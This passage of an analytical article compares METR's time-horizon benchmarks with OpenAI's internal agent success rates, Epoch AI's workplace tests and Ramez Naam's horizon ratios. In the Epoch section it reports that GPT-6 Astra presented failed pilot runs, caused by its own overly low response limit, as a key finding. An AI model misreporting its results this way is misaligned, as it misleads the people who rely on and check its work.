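The growth is hard to interpret because researchers choose the tasks, and as they learn what agents are good at, they can stop giving them the rest. Suppose a company uses agents only for monitoring, where they succeed 79% of the time, and for serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 20% to 40% of the requests, overall success rises from 36% to 47% even though the agents haven't improved. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where monitoring was one of the uses that grew most noticeably between January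 and August. But researchers were also giving agents longer and higher-level tasks, which could have hidden some of the improvement.

Counting only unaided successes makes the agents look worse than a METR-style test would. OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, the 35% unaided success rate would mean that more than 70% of those tasks succeeded, with or without help. Some of the helped tasks would surely have failed without it. In others, the researcher may have changed their mind about what they wanted, which never happens in METR's tests.

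Researchers evidently find the agents useful despite the failures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Interviewees still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop".

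### A horizon from OpenAI's own figures

Two success rates at different task lengths are just enough to draw METR's kind of curve. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
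| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not far from METR's recent 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly grows, because success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which made the curve of success against task length shallower. People can therefore argue that real-world progress is fast or slow depending on which horizon they cite.

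Neither estimate is precise, and the 80% horizons are well outside the range of the data. If success on the longer tasks in March had been 15% instead of 13%, the 50% horizon would have doubled every 3.6 months, and the 80% horizon would have nearly tripled over the period.

The horizons differ much more than their growth rates. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's November suite was about a working week, or 40 hours. That is 18 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's October figures, although OpenAI's researchers may have used several different models.

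### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the first round of results against a list of requirements they would expect an employee to meet. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task.

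GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that would be hard for an automatic scoring program to catch. It ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their response length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1, asked to design a graphic from examples of Epoch's style, included so much information that the chart communicated nothing clearly.

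A score of 65% is very different from a 65% success rate. If a job has 20 requirements and a model independently meets each one 95% of the time, it meets all 20 in 36% of attempts. It would look nearly ready on Epoch's scale but quite unreliable on METR's.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines many benchmark results into one score. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still not meet one organisation's standard for its own work.

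Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, so its collection will always show models failing. This makes the finding that no model passed less damning than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Keeping solved tasks in the average would give Epoch a better measure of progress. The scores also can't be used to confirm or refute any particular horizon, because they aren't tied to how long the tasks take people.

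### Naam's ratios

Ramez Naam has made the most direct comparison between METR's trend and work inside companies, using OpenAI's November figures and data from the documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In Naam's analysis, the 80% horizons that benchmarks would suggest for the companies' models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. By the same analysis, the leading 80% horizon as of 1 September is 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times as long as Google's.

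Naam reconstructed the benchmark horizons in these ratios from ECI scores; METR didn't measure them. Such a conversion uses models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon to estimate horizons for newer models that have only the score. His reconstructed figure for the leading 80% horizon in September is 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the smaller ratios use the same internal estimates, the companies' own models would have benchmark horizons of a little over six hours. The fairer comparison, which matches each company's work with its own models, therefore seems to give ratios about three-quarters smaller.

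In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, including that ECI may not be the ideal measure. The reconstruction does agree fairly well with METR's later measurement of GPT-6 Astra. METR's 80% horizons have usually been about a fifth of its 50% horizons, so a 50% horizon of a 40-hour week would correspond to an 80% horizon of about eight hours. The 80% horizon is a bigger weakness. Jonas Moss thinks METR's figures are about ten times too long, which would reduce the ratio of 33 to about 3, while Alexander Barry's estimates are about twice METR's, which would raise it to 66.

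Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison. Naam has little Anthropic data to test this, and he criticises the company for withholding it. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic says the share of its AI research work led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, so the figure can't be compared with OpenAI's unaided success rates. A lead by Anthropic could help explain the larger ratios, but not why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's work than their benchmark scores would suggest.

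The third objection concerns impossible tasks. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that nobody can fix or to test an idea that can't work. Even a few such requests would greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, this cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length but shortens the 50% horizon by only about a third.

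But impossible tasks can't explain the whole gap. A model with a 40-hour horizon and that slope should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks. About half of the requests would have to be impossible for that rate to fall to the 46% that OpenAI found. Impossible requests are probably common in research, but half seems too many for tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

The two sets of times may also differ in whose work they measure, because METR timed newcomers and OpenAI's estimates may describe its own researchers. In METR's small comparison, contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than maintainers on short jobs. Adding that to a 12-minute job would bring it to 76 to 105 minutes and reduce the 33-fold gap to about four- or fivefold.

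This correction is based on four timings, and it narrows the gap much less for longer jobs. At 50% success, adding the same number of minutes to OpenAI's implied horizon gives between three and four hours, still less than a tenth of a working week. So Naam's largest ratios overstate the gap, but a substantial gap remains after reasonable corrections, which supports Witkin's warning against reading METR's hours as hours of real work.

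Naam also argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. A fixed amount of extra time for newcomers can't explain the slower growth, because it would make an insider's horizon grow faster than a newcomer's in percentage terms. But the result depends heavily on choosing the 80% horizon, since the 50% horizon more than doubled between March and October.

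### What records of real work can show

OpenAI's records are good evidence of how often its agents finished the tasks its researchers gave them in a particular month. They measure performance on real work, including the unclear requests and unfamiliar code that METR leaves out. But the results depend on what one company chose to delegate, and a company that gave its agents only easy tasks would appear to have better agents.

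The same habits make it harder to measure how much agents have improved than how capable they are at one time. To tell whether the agents improved or researchers got better at delegating, OpenAI could restore its March code and give the October agents a random sample of the March requests. Completing 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks would mean the agents had improved as much as the published figures suggest, while completing 30% would mean most of the gain came from other changes, such as researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

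METR's November assessment of Anthropic has a similar limitation. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. But as The Rundown AI notes, the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

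OpenAI's data offer encouraging but thin evidence that benchmark gains carry over to real work. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would double 1.9 times between March and October, and OpenAI's figures imply about 1.4 doublings at 50% success. Most of the growth on METR's tasks could therefore be carrying over to OpenAI's research, even though the horizons there are much shorter. Changing one of the March figures by two percentage points would make the growth rates equal, but if the requests got easier over that period, much less of the progress may have carried over.
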